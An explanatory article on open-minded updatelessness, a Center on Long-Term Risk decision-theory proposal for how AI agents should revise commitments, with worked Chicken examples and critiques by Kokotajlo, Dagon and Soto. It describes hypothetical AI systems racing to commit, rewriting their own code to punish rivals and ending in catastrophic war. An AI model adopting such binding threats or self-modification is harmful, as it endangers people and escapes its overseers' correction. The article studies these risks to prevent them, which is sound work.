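# Open-minded updatelessness, a Center on Long-Term Risk proposal for AI agents

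## Why an AI agent might commit too early

Open-minded updatelessness is a proposed rule for how an AI agent should treat its commitments when it discovers a possibility it had never thought of. The rule belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and is meant for agents that follow the plan they would have chosen at the outset rather than do whatever looks best at the moment. Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and Sylvester Kollin set out the rule in *Open-minded updatelessness*, published on 10 July 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. Their work was part of the research of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which studies the worst outcomes advanced AI could bring about. They feared that an early AI system might commit to a course of action while it still understood too little, meet another system that had done the same, and end up in a catastrophic conflict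 that neither could back out of.

Why would a capable agent bind itself at all? A coin toss is enough to show the attraction.

### Acting on the plan or on the moment

In a problem that decision theorists call counterfactual mugging, someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, she works out whether you would have paid on heads and, if so, gives you $1,000.

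Suppose the coin lands heads. Paying now costs the agent $100 and earns it nothing, because the coin did not land tails. An *updateful* agent, which always chooses the best act given everything it has observed so far, keeps its money. But if offered a contract before the toss that forced it to pay, the same agent would have signed. The contract costs $100 half the time and earns $1,000 the other half, so signing is worth $450 in expectation, while an agent that will refuse to pay can expect nothing. The agent's earlier and later judgements conflict, and without a contract it acts on the later one.

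An *updateless* agent pays. It starts from its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before it takes any evidence into account. It uses these to choose the best *policy*, a full plan of what it will do in each situation it might meet, and follows that policy whatever it observes later. The policy can prescribe one act for heads and another for tails, but the agent still cares about the tails world after heads has come up. It behaves as though it had signed the contract, even if nobody offered one.

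The person tossing the coin doesn't need to be a perfect predictor either. If she predicts correctly 55 percent of the time, whichever policy the agent has, paying and refusing have the same expected value at these stakes ($225), and if she is any more accurate, paying is worth more. If the agent is a computer program, she could predict its choice by running a copy of it and telling the copy that the coin landed heads.

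The best-known theory of this kind is Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent chooses the whole policy with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each outcome weighted by its probability under the agent's prior, the probabilities it started with. In his LessWrong entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2026), Abram Demski writes that UDT works well on well-defined problems to which the prior gives high probability, but that in some senses it does not learn. Because the agent judges every policy by its prior, it depends heavily on that prior being sensible.

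### Why visible commitment wins at Chicken

The coin toss involves no rival. Add one, and binding oneself becomes a weapon.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and each can swerve or dare (keep going). Each driver's best outcome is to dare while the other swerves. Swerving alone is humiliating, but far better than the crash that follows if both dare. So each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. A pair of strategies is a Nash equilibrium when neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. Chicken has two equilibria without randomising, one in favour of each driver, and a third in which both drivers choose at random and therefore sometimes crash. If the drivers are evenly matched, the payoffs alone give no reason to expect one driver to win rather than the other.

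A driver in a game of chicken can win by tearing out the steering wheel and throwing it from the window where the other driver can see. The other driver's best reply is then to swerve, because the first car no longer can. The economist Thomas Schelling built much of his work on tactics of this sort. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for the economics prize he shared that year, gives the general principle that a party can win concessions by worsening its own options. For example, a general burns the bridges behind his troops so that the enemy will know they cannot retreat. The tactic works only if the commitment is irreversible or very hard to undo, and only if the rival learns of it. The danger is that both sides may make incompatible commitments that neither can undo.

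Some commitments prevent conflict. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a version of Chicken in which two countries dispute a territory and each can mobilise its army or hold back. If one country can bind itself in advance to mobilise if and only if its neighbour does, the neighbour has nothing to gain by mobilising, and both hold back. The effect of a commitment therefore depends heavily on what the agent commits to and how well it understands the other side at the time.

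An updateless agent can commit to daring in a game of Chicken without a physical act such as throwing away its steering wheel, as long as its rival can predict it. If its policy is to dare even after it sees the rival dare, a rival that foresees this will swerve. An updateful agent cannot get the same result by bluffing. Once it sees the rival dare, it will swerve because that is then its best option, and a rival that understands this will dare. Macé and colleagues conclude that agents known to be updateless have a strategic advantage over updateful ones, and that this could push agents to become updateless as soon as they can.

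### The commitment race

Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that such pressure could end badly. His argument concerns agents he calls consequentialists, a term he uses more narrowly than usual. They choose entirely by expected consequences and do not care whether their options result from someone's earlier malice.

Agents like this threaten others whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate. They also give in to credible threats, because once a threat is in place, giving in has better consequences than resisting. Kokotajlo calls them "bullies" for the first habit and "cowards" for the second. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can largely dictate what the other does, whether they are playing Chicken, dividing a pie or trading threats. In ordinary life, repeated dealings and a reputation to protect soften this, but they may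 not when the stakes are high enough.

Which agent commits "first" here depends on what each has learned when it chooses, not on clock time, because an agent yields to the commitments it already knows about. Merely thinking about an opponent can therefore put an agent at a disadvantage, since predicting a rival's move is a rough way of observing it. Suppose one agent concludes that its rival is going to dare. Its best reply is then to swerve, and if the rival can follow this reasoning, it has a reason to dare that it might otherwise have lacked. Had the agent stopped thinking earlier and settled on daring, the rival might have been the one to swerve. Even general reflection on the game's incentives can have this effect, since it also reveals something about what the other side will choose.

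So each agent has a motive to commit before it has thought very much. Going updateless is an especially tempting way to do this because, as Kokotajlo puts it, it amounts to making a whole bunch of commitments at once. The result is a *commitment race*, in which each agent gains by committing a little sooner than the others, so all of them commit before thinking enough. They would all do better if everyone took longer to learn about the world and about one another.

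The disaster comes when two agents commit without knowing about each other. *The Commitment Races problem* describes two AI systems that think for a while about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish anyone who bullies them. One defines bullying as demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution allows, and the other as demanding more than the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution allows. Both are respectable formulas for a fair deal. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two parties' gains, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. The two can easily disagree. For example, suppose the second party can gain at most 10, and also at most 20 minus twice whatever the first party gains. The Nash solution gives 5 to the first party and 10 to the second, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each about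 6.7. If each party sincerely holds to the formula that favours it, each will see the other as an extortionist. In Kokotajlo's story, they end up in all-out war years after making their commitments.

Agents could still get caught in the race even if they were not consequentialists in the narrow sense, but cared how an incentive arose and refused to reward threats. Refusing would make bullying much less rewarding. But the two systems in the story have already adopted a policy of refusing, and they fight because their policies differ on what to refuse.

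Kokotajlo argues that even a highly intelligent system might not foresee the danger of a commitment race in time, because the race does its damage early, before the system is as wise as it will later become. Although ruinous threats are fairly rare among people, he says a machine could make a devastating commitment by changing its own code, could find it much easier to prove that it had done so, and might have less of a reputation to lose or less to fear from retaliation. He adds that people do carry out brutal threats too, particularly where no authority restrains them. When he first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he says he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself.

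These arguments rest on examples rather than evidence of how any AI system has behaved, and Kokotajlo labelled his claims as strong, vaguely stated and weakly held. He was not certain that the problem was a big one, but thought it more likely to be big if agents can engage in acausal trade, where they bargain without communicating by each predicting what the other would do. In a note added in September 2020, he still ranked the problem among the most important things to be thinking about.

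### What the agent has not thought of

An agent that commits early has less information, but a good plan can allow for ordinary uncertainty. For example, an agent that is unsure whether its rival is stubborn can assign that possibility a probability, say one in ten, and choose a policy that does well on balance.

Macé and colleagues focus on a different kind of ignorance, which they call *unawareness*: not having conceived of a possibility, as opposed to thinking it unlikely. In their board game example, a player who knows of a rule but wonders whether it applies tonight is uncertain. A player who discovers midgame a rule they had no idea existed was unaware of it until then, so they could not have planned around it or even thought it improbable.

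Under the standard method, Bayesian updating, evidence shifts probability among hypotheses the agent already has. If the agent divides all its probability between "my rival is timid" and "my rival is bold", no observation can move any of it to a third description. When the agent does think of a third description (an event called *awareness growth*), Bayesian updating doesn't determine how probable it should be, so the agent has to choose new starting probabilities for all three.

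An updateful agent can cope with thinking of a possibility its prior left out, since it was going to reconsider its next act anyway. An updateless agent has a bigger problem, because it used the old prior to choose its whole policy. Even an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more, doesn't have time to think of everything relevant before committing, because it is racing other agents to commit first.

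Macé and colleagues single out the possibility that a rival holds a view of fairness the AI has never considered. An AI might have only ever conceived of rivals that yield when yielding is in their interest. Under that prior, a firm commitment to take the larger share looks almost free of risk, so the AI makes it. It then meets a system that has bound itself, on principles the AI had never imagined, to reject such a division whatever the consequences. The AI's commitment was sound under its original prior, but might have been terrible under one that included such rivals. The AI must now either hold to its plan regardless, which Macé and colleagues call closed-minded, or ask what it should have committed to in the first place, which is the open-minded approach they favour.

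### What the Center on Long-Term Risk wanted

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) is interested in this puzzle because it aims to reduce "s-risks", which its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022) describes as futures in which a significant fraction of all sentient beings is locked into intense suffering. CLR considered such futures most likely to involve transformative AI, and it spent most of its research effort on how to keep AI systems out of catastrophic conflict. Clifton led its group on the causes of conflict, and Macé was a member. Kollin had written two posts on decision theory as a CLR summer fellow. Kokotajlo had also worked at CLR, until he left for OpenAI early in 2022. By the end of that year, the conflict group listed "preventing commitment races" as a possible intervention.

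A year later Clifton, by then executive director, wrote in CLR's review of 2023 that many researchers in the area saw commitment races as a potentially important driver of conflict involving AI systems, though he cited no survey of their views. He also acknowledged that the field had lacked a precise account of how such races would lead to conflict, and reported significant progress on one. That progress is hard for outsiders to judge because most of the work is not public. *Open-minded updatelessness* is one of the few pieces he listed as published. Another strand of the work concerned safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to the way parties bargain that leave all of them at least as well off as before.

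Macé and colleagues hoped that their line of research would eventually yield concrete recommendations for the people who will supervise advanced AI, assuming AI systems stay under human direction long enough for advice to matter. Clifton planned to begin drafting an "overseer's manual" in the first half of 2024 to help supervisors stop their systems from locking in catastrophic bargaining policies. One of its basic recommendations was to leave the hardest bargaining questions to wiser successors.

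## What the proposal tells an agent to do

A *closed-minded* agent keeps to its original policy whatever new possibility it thinks of. Macé and colleagues grant that such an agent is consistent. But sometimes it can't carry out the policy. For example, it might discover a rule that makes one of its planned moves impossible. It then needs a fallback, such as the closest policy it can still follow.

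An *open-minded* agent works out what it should have committed to by imagining itself back at "time 0", the standpoint from which it decided to go updateless. It considers all the possibilities it is now aware of and works out the probabilities it now thinks it should have assigned to them at time 0. These probabilities are its *open-minded prior*. It then starts following the policy that is best by that prior. Macé and colleagues call this rule *ex-ante optimal open-minded updatelessness* (EA-OMU), where "ex ante" means judged from before any evidence came in.

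The agent can choose only among policies that are consistent with what it has already done. If it has paid a deposit, it cannot switch to a policy of never paying one, however good that policy now looks. It chooses again each time its awareness grows.

An open-minded agent is still updateless. When it thinks of a new possibility, it revises its list of what could have been true, but it keeps judging policies as if it had not yet observed anything.

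### Chicken against a predictor

Macé and colleagues illustrate the rule with a version of Chicken in which one driver, the predictor, moves first. The other driver, Alice, sees that move before making her own. Her best outcome is 0, which she gets if she dares and the predictor swerves. She gets −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if they crash.

A normal predictor foresees Alice's policy perfectly and chooses its best reply. If she will dare whatever happens, it swerves and she gets 0. If she will swerve when dared, it dares and she gets −1. So if Alice expects only normal predictors, she should always dare.

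In Chicken, a "crazy" predictor dares (refuses to swerve) whatever the agent's policy is. It may do so by mistake or because it prefers a crash to backing down, which need not be irrational. Macé and colleagues concede that such a driver may be quite unlikely in Chicken, but it represents more plausible rivals, such as those with unfamiliar principles of fairness.

Suppose first that Alice knows about both types and gives the crazy one a prior probability of p. If she always dares, she gets 0 against a normal predictor and −10 against a crazy one, for an expected payoff of −10p. If she swerves when dared, both types dare and she gets −1. She should therefore swerve when dared if p is greater than 1/10. Her other two policies are no better, since always swerving also gets her −1, and swerving only when the predictor swerves gives up her best outcome and still leads to a crash with the crazy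 type.

Now suppose that Alice has never thought of the crazy type. Always daring looks perfectly safe to her, so she adopts it. Macé and colleagues assume that she will think of the crazy type if she sees the predictor dare, though they note that she might instead suspect that her senses had deceived her. Her policy has to cover three possible histories, because a history now includes what she is aware of as well as what she has seen:

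- She sees the predictor swerve and knows only of normal predictors.
- She sees the predictor dare and still knows only of normal predictors. This never happens in the model, but it is how she imagined being dared when she made her plan.
- She sees the predictor dare and now knows of both types.

Alice planned to dare in the histories she could foresee. Once she knows of both types, a closed-minded Alice still dares, while an EA-OMU Alice forms an open-minded prior and swerves if it puts p above 1/10. A normal predictor can also foresee her choice. If she would still dare, it swerves, and she never discovers the crazy type. If she would swerve, it dares and profits from her change of mind, which is the main objection to EA-OMU.

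Alice can still crash if she is open-minded. If her new prior puts p at 0.05, EA-OMU requires her to dare even after the predictor has dared. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so this one must be crazy, and she is certain to crash. She accepts this for the same reason that an updateless agent pays in counterfactual mugging, which is that the policy does better on average when judged from the outset.

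### Why Alice cannot simply update

The open-minded prior does not come from Bayesian updating. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E as

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

If H was not among the agent's original hypotheses, P(H) is zero. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021) point out in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* that it then stays at zero forever. Alice's position is even worse because she was certain that the predictor would swerve. When it dares, P(E) is also zero, and the rule gives zero divided by zero.

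EA-OMU has her add the crazy type to her prior but not update on what she has seen. If she did update, she would be updateful again: she would reason that only a crazy predictor dares against someone who always dares, conclude that this one is crazy, and swerve. A normal predictor would foresee this and dare as well, so she would lose the advantage of her commitment.

*Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) studies agents who observe something that none of their hypotheses allowed. In one example, a colonial governor in India pays a bounty for dead cobras, and the number of cobras goes up because local people breed them for the money and some escape. He can tell from the increase that his picture of the situation was wrong, but not what to believe instead. The paper shows that an agent who keeps re-evaluating its beliefs in this way may never arrive at correct ones,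 even after infinitely many rounds. Alice could likewise replace one bad prior with another.

### How the three kinds of agent compare

The game's payoffs are enough to compare EA-OMU with its rivals. An updateful Alice swerves when the predictor dares, so both types of predictor dare against her.

Alice's expected payoff, judged by the prior that includes the crazy type (own calculation from the payoffs above):

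| Kind of agent | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Updateful | −1 | −1 |
| Closed-minded | −0.5 | −2 |
| EA-OMU | −0.5 | −1 |

When crazy predictors are rare, EA-OMU keeps the benefit of updatelessness, because normal predictors still swerve. When they are more common, it avoids the closed-minded agent's crashes. It always matches the better of the other two in this game because the table uses the same prior that the EA-OMU agent uses to choose its policy. But if Alice puts p at 0.2 when only one predictor in fifty is crazy, she gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would average −0.2.

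### Where the new prior comes from

Much therefore depends on how Alice arrives at p, and EA-OMU does not settle this. Macé and colleagues treat the method for setting priors as an input to their model. They like the idea of an agent that uses general principles to assign probabilities to any set of possibilities, and reapplies them whenever the set grows.

One such principle is indifference, which gives every hypothesis the same probability. With two types of predictor, p is 1/2 and Alice swerves. But the answer depends on how she divides up the possibilities. If she distinguishes ten varieties of normal predictor, the crazy type gets a probability of only 1/11 and she dares. Macé and colleagues use indifference only as an unrealistic illustration. They suggest that a more sensible Alice might consider what evolutionary processes could have shaped her rivals and how often these would produce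 a driver who wants to crash. She could also favour simpler or more natural hypotheses, although applying such principles in full would often take too much computation.

Another approach starts from the old prior. Under *reverse Bayesianism*, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013, the old hypotheses lose some probability to the new one but stay in the same ratio to each other. Suppose an agent thought its rival was timid with probability 0.6 and bold with probability 0.4. If it then gives 0.1 to a newly discovered stubborn type, the others fall to 0.54 and 0.36. The choice of 0.1 does not come from the rule, though. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) point out in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence* that the rule does not fully determine the new probabilities, and they propose a further assumption to narrow them down. The rule allows any value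 of p for Alice, because she began with a single hypothesis and so has no ratio to preserve.

Even where reverse Bayesianism does apply, it can give the wrong answer. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, imagine that you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning your surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to you. An affair now seems less likely relative to the possibility that they are just warm friends, even though you had already thought of both. It is reasonable for the ratio of these two probabilities to change, because the new possibility bears on the old ones. A defender could say that becoming aware of the party left the ratio unchanged and that you then learned something else that changed it, but Steele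 and Stefánsson find this second step artificial.

Simply discovering that one has missed something can have a similar effect. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of an agent that is fairly sure it understands a situation completely, so it takes another agent's odd behaviour as a sign of irrationality. When it becomes aware of a fact it had never considered, it realises that its understanding was incomplete and thinks it more likely that the other agent had good reasons. An AI that has dismissed a rival's demands as senseless might need to reconsider in the same way.

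Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, uses a pair of examples to raise a deeper problem. In one, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. Until now, "the singer is Bob" and "the singer is a tenant" both had a probability of 0.5. If every old ratio stays fixed, these two must remain equal, which leaves no probability for the singer being the other tenant. The natural response is to keep Bob and the landlord equally likely and let the probability that the singer is a tenant rise.

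In the companion example, someone is about to toss a fair ten-pence coin. You believe that the tails side always shows a lion, and then find out that on some coins it shows Stonehenge. This example has the same formal structure as the first, with heads in place of the landlord, tails in place of a tenant, and the lion in place of Bob. But this time you should keep heads and tails equally likely and lower the probability of the lion. Mahtani argues that no formal restriction on reverse Bayesianism seems able to give both answers. She thinks the cases differ in your existing disposition towards possibilities you had not consciously considered, which shows in how surprised you would be to find that they were true. So Alice needs more than her old probabilities to set her new ones.

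Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that Mahtani's cases require a theory of how an agent revises its set of possibilities, and that this theory must come before any rule for assigning probabilities to them. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows*, writes that epistemologists have no satisfactory account of how beliefs should change in such cases. EA-OMU thus specifies which question an agent should ask, but in Alice's game the answer changes between p = 0.09 and p = 0.11, and nobody has a method that could reliably distinguish these values.

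The philosopher Chris Meacham's cohesive decision theory, which is related to EA-OMU, can face the same difficulty. In his theory, an agent estimates its initial probabilities, which he calls an ur-prior, and acts on the plan that is best by them. If the ur-prior is the one the agent should have had with greater awareness, then it changes as awareness grows, and the theory comes very close to EA-OMU. Meacham's agent would then also need to know what that prior should have been.

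### Open-minded Bayesianism

Macé and colleagues took the term "open-minded" from *New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016), a paper on how scientists can take up a new hypothesis in the middle of an inquiry. In its main example, a food inspector tests dishes from a restaurant for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 percent chance of being infected if the kitchen follows the rules and a 20 percent chance if it doesn't. All five dishes test positive, and she then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated.

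She would like to count the five results in favour of contamination, even though she had them before she thought of it. Wenmackers and Romeijn allow this by giving her a *catch-all* hypothesis from the start, meaning "none of the hypotheses I have formulated". In their preferred version, contamination's prior comes out of the catch-all's share, and the old hypotheses keep their ratios. She then applies the old evidence to the enlarged set. Suppose contamination gets a prior of 1 percent and the two original hypotheses split the rest equally. The five positive results raise the probability of contamination above 98 percent.

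The inspector revises her prior and then updates on what she has seen, while Alice only revises her prior. Both have to guard against hindsight, which can badly mislead a learner. A standard Bayesian whose prior includes the true hypothesis will, with probability 1, end up predicting correctly. Sterkenburg and de Heide proved that the open-minded versions lose this guarantee if new hypotheses never stop arriving.

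If someone tosses a fair coin 20 times, the true hypothesis gives the exact sequence of results a probability of about one in a million. A hypothesis invented afterwards to fit those results gives it a probability of 1. Even with a prior of one in a million, the invented hypothesis now looks about as likely as the true one, and it may make a wildly wrong prediction about the next toss. If people keep proposing hypotheses like this at long enough intervals, the learner's predictions never converge.

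Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is to give a new hypothesis no credit for results that came in before anyone proposed it. They treat it as having predicted those results exactly as well as the learner did, so it enters with its prior unchanged, and they limit the total prior available to new hypotheses. This restores the guarantee for predictions of the next result, though they leave open whether it also holds for predictions further ahead.

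Their theorem concerns learning from data, so it doesn't show that EA-OMU fails. But Alice, who has just watched a predictor dare, faces a similar temptation to persuade herself that she should have thought crazy predictors likely all along. Like the repair, EA-OMU requires an agent not to count an event in favour of the hypothesis it brought to mind.

### Would a catch-all do instead?

Perhaps Alice could have avoided this by reserving some probability for "something I have not thought of" and committing more cautiously. Dagon, a LessWrong commenter, made a similar point when the proposal appeared, arguing that Alice can be more conservative if she knows her model is imperfect, but that this only means she has a different prior. On this view, she can maximise expected value under that prior without having to account for future changes of mind.

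The authors replied that Alice can and should include a catch-all, and that it might well prevent some bad commitments. But she still has to decide what to do when she becomes aware of a specific possibility that the catch-all covered. She can keep judging her policy as her less aware self would, or judge it by the prior she now thinks she should have had, and these can lead to different acts.

Suppose that in the game Alice reserves a probability of 0.05 for hypotheses she hasn't thought of (the catch-all) and commits to daring. She then thinks of the crazy type, a rival who always dares, and concludes that she should have given it 0.2. If new hypotheses can only take probability from the catch-all, as in Wenmackers and Romeijn's scheme, the crazy type can never get more than 0.05 and she will keep daring. EA-OMU has no such cap, so she swerves. The catch-all also gives her little help in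 choosing an initial policy, because she needs to estimate how daring would turn out against a rival she cannot describe. To assume that this rival always dares, she would already have to have thought of the crazy type.

Philosophers disagree about whether to model awareness growth with a catch-all. Steele and Stefánsson prefer not to, and instead replace the agent's old set of possibilities with a new one. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, argues that the usual case against catch-alls fails and that orthodox Bayesianism is well suited to awareness growth. Even if de Canson is right, an updateless agent must still choose whether its original prior or a revised one should govern its policy. The proposal favors revising, on the grounds that an agent that knows its awareness is limited has good reason to defer to a version of itself that has thought of more possibilities.

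Dagon also appealed to a principle called conservation of expected evidence: if an agent expects future evidence to make a hypothesis more likely on average, it should raise the probability now. The reply was that Alice has no such expectation, since she has no concept of a crazy predictor. She may know that her awareness will grow without expecting this to favour one policy over another. Stefánsson, in a talk on joint work with Steele, argues that rationality places hardly any general constraints on how agents respond to awareness growth, but surprisingly strict ones on how they can expect to respond. A version of the principle may therefore apply to an agent that can foresee its own change of mind, even though it does not apply to Alice.

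## Whether it prevents exploitation and races to commit

EA-OMU saves Alice from crashing into crazy predictors, but it also gives normal predictors a way to beat her. If her new prior would give the crazy type a probability p above 1/10, a normal predictor dares so that she thinks of that type and swerves. She then gets −1, whereas the same predictor would have swerved and left her with 0 if she had been closed-minded.

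Macé and colleagues call an agent with this weakness awareness-growth exploitable. The label applies if, for some prior and some type of adversary, two things are true:

- The adversary's best policy makes the agent aware of something new.
- Against that adversary, the policies the agent now thinks best do strictly worse than the ones it thought best before.

The second condition depends only on how the agent does against that one adversary, not on its average results across all the rivals it might meet. An agent can therefore be exploitable even if its policy is the best one available to it.

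### The unexploitable version

The proposal's other rule, *unexploitable open-minded updatelessness* (UE-OMU), removes the weakness. An agent that follows it does what EA-OMU prescribes unless changing its policy would make it exploitable, in which case it keeps its old policy.

Alice's payoffs when the crazy type has a prior probability of 0.2 (own calculation):

| Kind of agent | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor | Average |
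|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded or UE-OMU | 0 | −10 | −2 |
| EA-OMU | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Aware of both types from the start | −1 | −1 | −1 |

In this game UE-OMU gives the same result as closed-mindedness. Alice crashes into every crazy predictor she meets, even though she knows by then that swerving would have been the better plan. Once p is above 1/10, planning to swerve is best by her new prior but makes her exploitable, so she can avoid exploitation only by planning to dare. The same conflict can arise wherever an adversary can reveal a fact that changes the agent's mind in the adversary's favour. The change hurts the agent in the worlds where the adversary reveals the fact, but it may still be right on average.

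Macé and colleagues prefer EA-OMU because they think UE-OMU gives too much weight to avoiding exploitation. If Alice endorses her new prior and won't accept a policy that is worse by that prior, she has to tolerate some exploitation. UE-OMU is also less of a compromise than it sounds, because an agent following it would keep its old commitments in hard bargaining, where the proposal was supposed to help. The agent would still change its plans on learning that roads can flood, since no other agent could exploit that change.

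Dagon, the commenter who wanted Alice simply to be more cautious, also objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up value. Macé and colleagues replied that Alice gives up nothing in expectation by the prior she now thinks she should have had. The table supports this. Being open-minded lowers her payoff by 1 against the normal predictors, who make up four-fifths of the total, and raises it by 9 against the rest, so she loses 0.8 and gains 1.8 in expectation. Dagon answered that the actual mix of opponents matters, and if crazy predictors are really much rarer than Alice thinks, she does lose by swerving.

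### Daring some of the time

In the worked game, Alice can choose only policies that prescribe a definite act in each history. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter suggested that an agent facing a rival committed to daring should still dare often enough to make the rival regret committing. Another pointed out that an agent can use random numbers that even a far more powerful rival cannot predict.

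Suppose the normal predictor has the same payoffs as Alice, so that it loses 1 by swerving and 10 in a crash. If she dares with a probability just above 1/10 after seeing it dare, it does better to swerve, so it swerves and she gets 0. Against a crazy predictor she averages about −1.9, because she crashes one time in ten. With p at 0.2 her overall average is about −0.38, which is far better than anything in the table, and the normal predictor can no longer exploit her. She does better by always swerving only when p is above about 0.53, and then she is exploitable again.

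So the two rules conflict partly because Alice has so few policies to choose from. But the remedy works only if the predictor can read her odds accurately and dislikes crashing as much as she does. She must also be willing to go through with the crash, which for AI systems could mean a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe. Martín Soto, who has worked on updatelessness with Abram Demski, raised the further difficulty that a rival may have its own policy of punishing anyone whose idea of fairness differs too much from its own. Whether punishing such a rival deters it depends on what each side believed beforehand.

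### A race to shape what others think of

Kokotajlo, whose essay first described commitment races, argued in the comments on the proposal that EA-OMU does not end them. Agents that follow it keep revising their priors as they become aware of strategies they had not imagined. An agent can therefore do something outlandish to make the others take that possibility seriously. When they ask what they should have committed to, they will conclude that they should have given way, and do so. Each agent then has a reason to make an outlandish commitment before the others do.

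The proposal's answer was that the agent is no worse off than if it had known everything from the start. An Alice who had always known about crazy predictors, and thought them likely enough, would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of her too. The last two rows of the table are indeed identical.

Kokotajlo was not satisfied, because the same excuse applies to ordinary exploitation. If someone learns that you give in to threats and threatens you, you would also have wanted to give in had you known the threat was coming. The reply was that Alice need not have known that her rival would dare, only that some rivals dare whatever she does. If Kokotajlo agreed that an agent should swerve when such rivals are common enough, then even a fully aware agent must accept some exploitation, because it doesn't know whom it is dealing with.

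A second part of the reply was that EA-OMU gives others an incentive to make Alice aware only of things she would have wanted to know at the outset. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a rival can choose which things to reveal. Suppose Alice has never considered two facts. The first is that crazy predictors exist, and if she learned only this, she would set p at 0.2. The second is that such drivers seldom survive for long, which would lower p to 0.05. A normal predictor who dares reveals only the first fact, so Alice swerves and gets −1. She would have dared if she had known both facts or neither. She would have wanted to know each fact, but learning only the first leaves her worse off. The table compares her with an Alice who is aware of exactly the same possibilities, not one who is aware of everything relevant.

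Dagon remarked that a crazy opponent is interchangeable with a normal one that committed first, which strengthens Kokotajlo's case. If that is right, p depends partly on how many rivals have rushed to commit, and they have more reason to rush if they expect open-minded agents to swerve. As more of them rush, p rises and swerving becomes an even better policy.

Kokotajlo granted that it may be harder to influence what an agent thinks its prior should have been than to influence its ordinary beliefs. If Alice already knows about crazy predictors and puts p at 0.05, she does not give way when she sees one more rival dare, whereas an updateful agent gives way every time. To exploit her, a rival must raise a possibility that is new to her and that she thinks deserved enough probability from the start. He thought this at least made EA-OMU better than naive consequentialism, but he wanted to see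 in detail how much of the problem it solved.

The probability needed to make Alice swerve depends on the stakes. If a crash is C times as bad as giving way, and Alice must choose between always daring and always swerving, she should swerve whenever p is above 1/C. The threshold is 1/10 in the worked game, but it would be 1/1,000 if a crash were 1,000 times as bad as giving way. In the catastrophic conflicts that CLR worries about, a rival would therefore need to make its outlandish strategy only slightly credible.

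### Facts an agent could have worked out

Kokotajlo's other objection was about the kind of knowledge EA-OMU asks an agent to set aside. He doubted that anyone can cleanly separate what an agent has observed from what it has worked out by reasoning. Even if that is possible, he thought agents that learn about each other by reasoning would still race to commit.

Unlike the result of a coin toss, the trillionth digit of pi is settled by mathematics alone, but an agent that has not computed it can still be unsure whether it is odd or even. Decision theorists call this *logical uncertainty*, and one version of counterfactual mugging uses the digit in place of the coin. Before computing the digit, the agent would like to be the kind that pays, but afterwards it knows that the other case was never possible.

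An agent might think of a mathematical claim for the first time and see a proof of it at the same moment. Under EA-OMU, the agent should disregard the proof and ask how probable the claim should have seemed at the outset. But researchers do not know how to assign these probabilities, called logical priors. Defenders of the proposal agreed that this was a real problem, but said that it affected every decision theory that relies on logical priors.

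That is a fair defence of EA-OMU against other updateless rules, but it doesn't help much with races. How a rival's program will act in a given situation is a logical fact, so an agent that works out its rival's next move is learning something of this kind. Macé and colleagues left logical uncertainty for future work, along with what an agent should do when it discovers a better principle for setting priors. Another commenter thought researchers should tackle these questions first because so much else depends on them.

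### Learning weakens commitment

Soto argued in 2024 that the difficulty goes deeper than any one rule. He was responding to a view he had often heard, that conflict between advanced systems won't be a problem because superintelligences will simply be updateless. (Anthony DiGiovanni, who leads CLR's work on safe Pareto improvements, takes a related position. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds several common arguments for expecting this unconvincing and overconfident.)

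According to Soto, an agent that lets its action depend on a piece of information can respond well to it, but also gives power to anyone who can control or predict that information. Drivers in Chicken face this tradeoff when deciding whether to let their own move depend on the other driver's, and Soto thinks the same tradeoff applies to every piece of information.

Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards what to use. If the procedure for deciding depends on what the agent has learned, a rival can manipulate that procedure. If it doesn't, the agent isn't using what it learned. He also doesn't think an agent ever knows enough to stop. A more advanced system understands more game theory, but its rivals are also more advanced, and the value of a commitment depends on how they will react.

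He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will coordinate easily, without falling into commitment races. But he did not claim to have proved that no solution exists, and he thought agents might find that some kinds of information are usually safe to learn.

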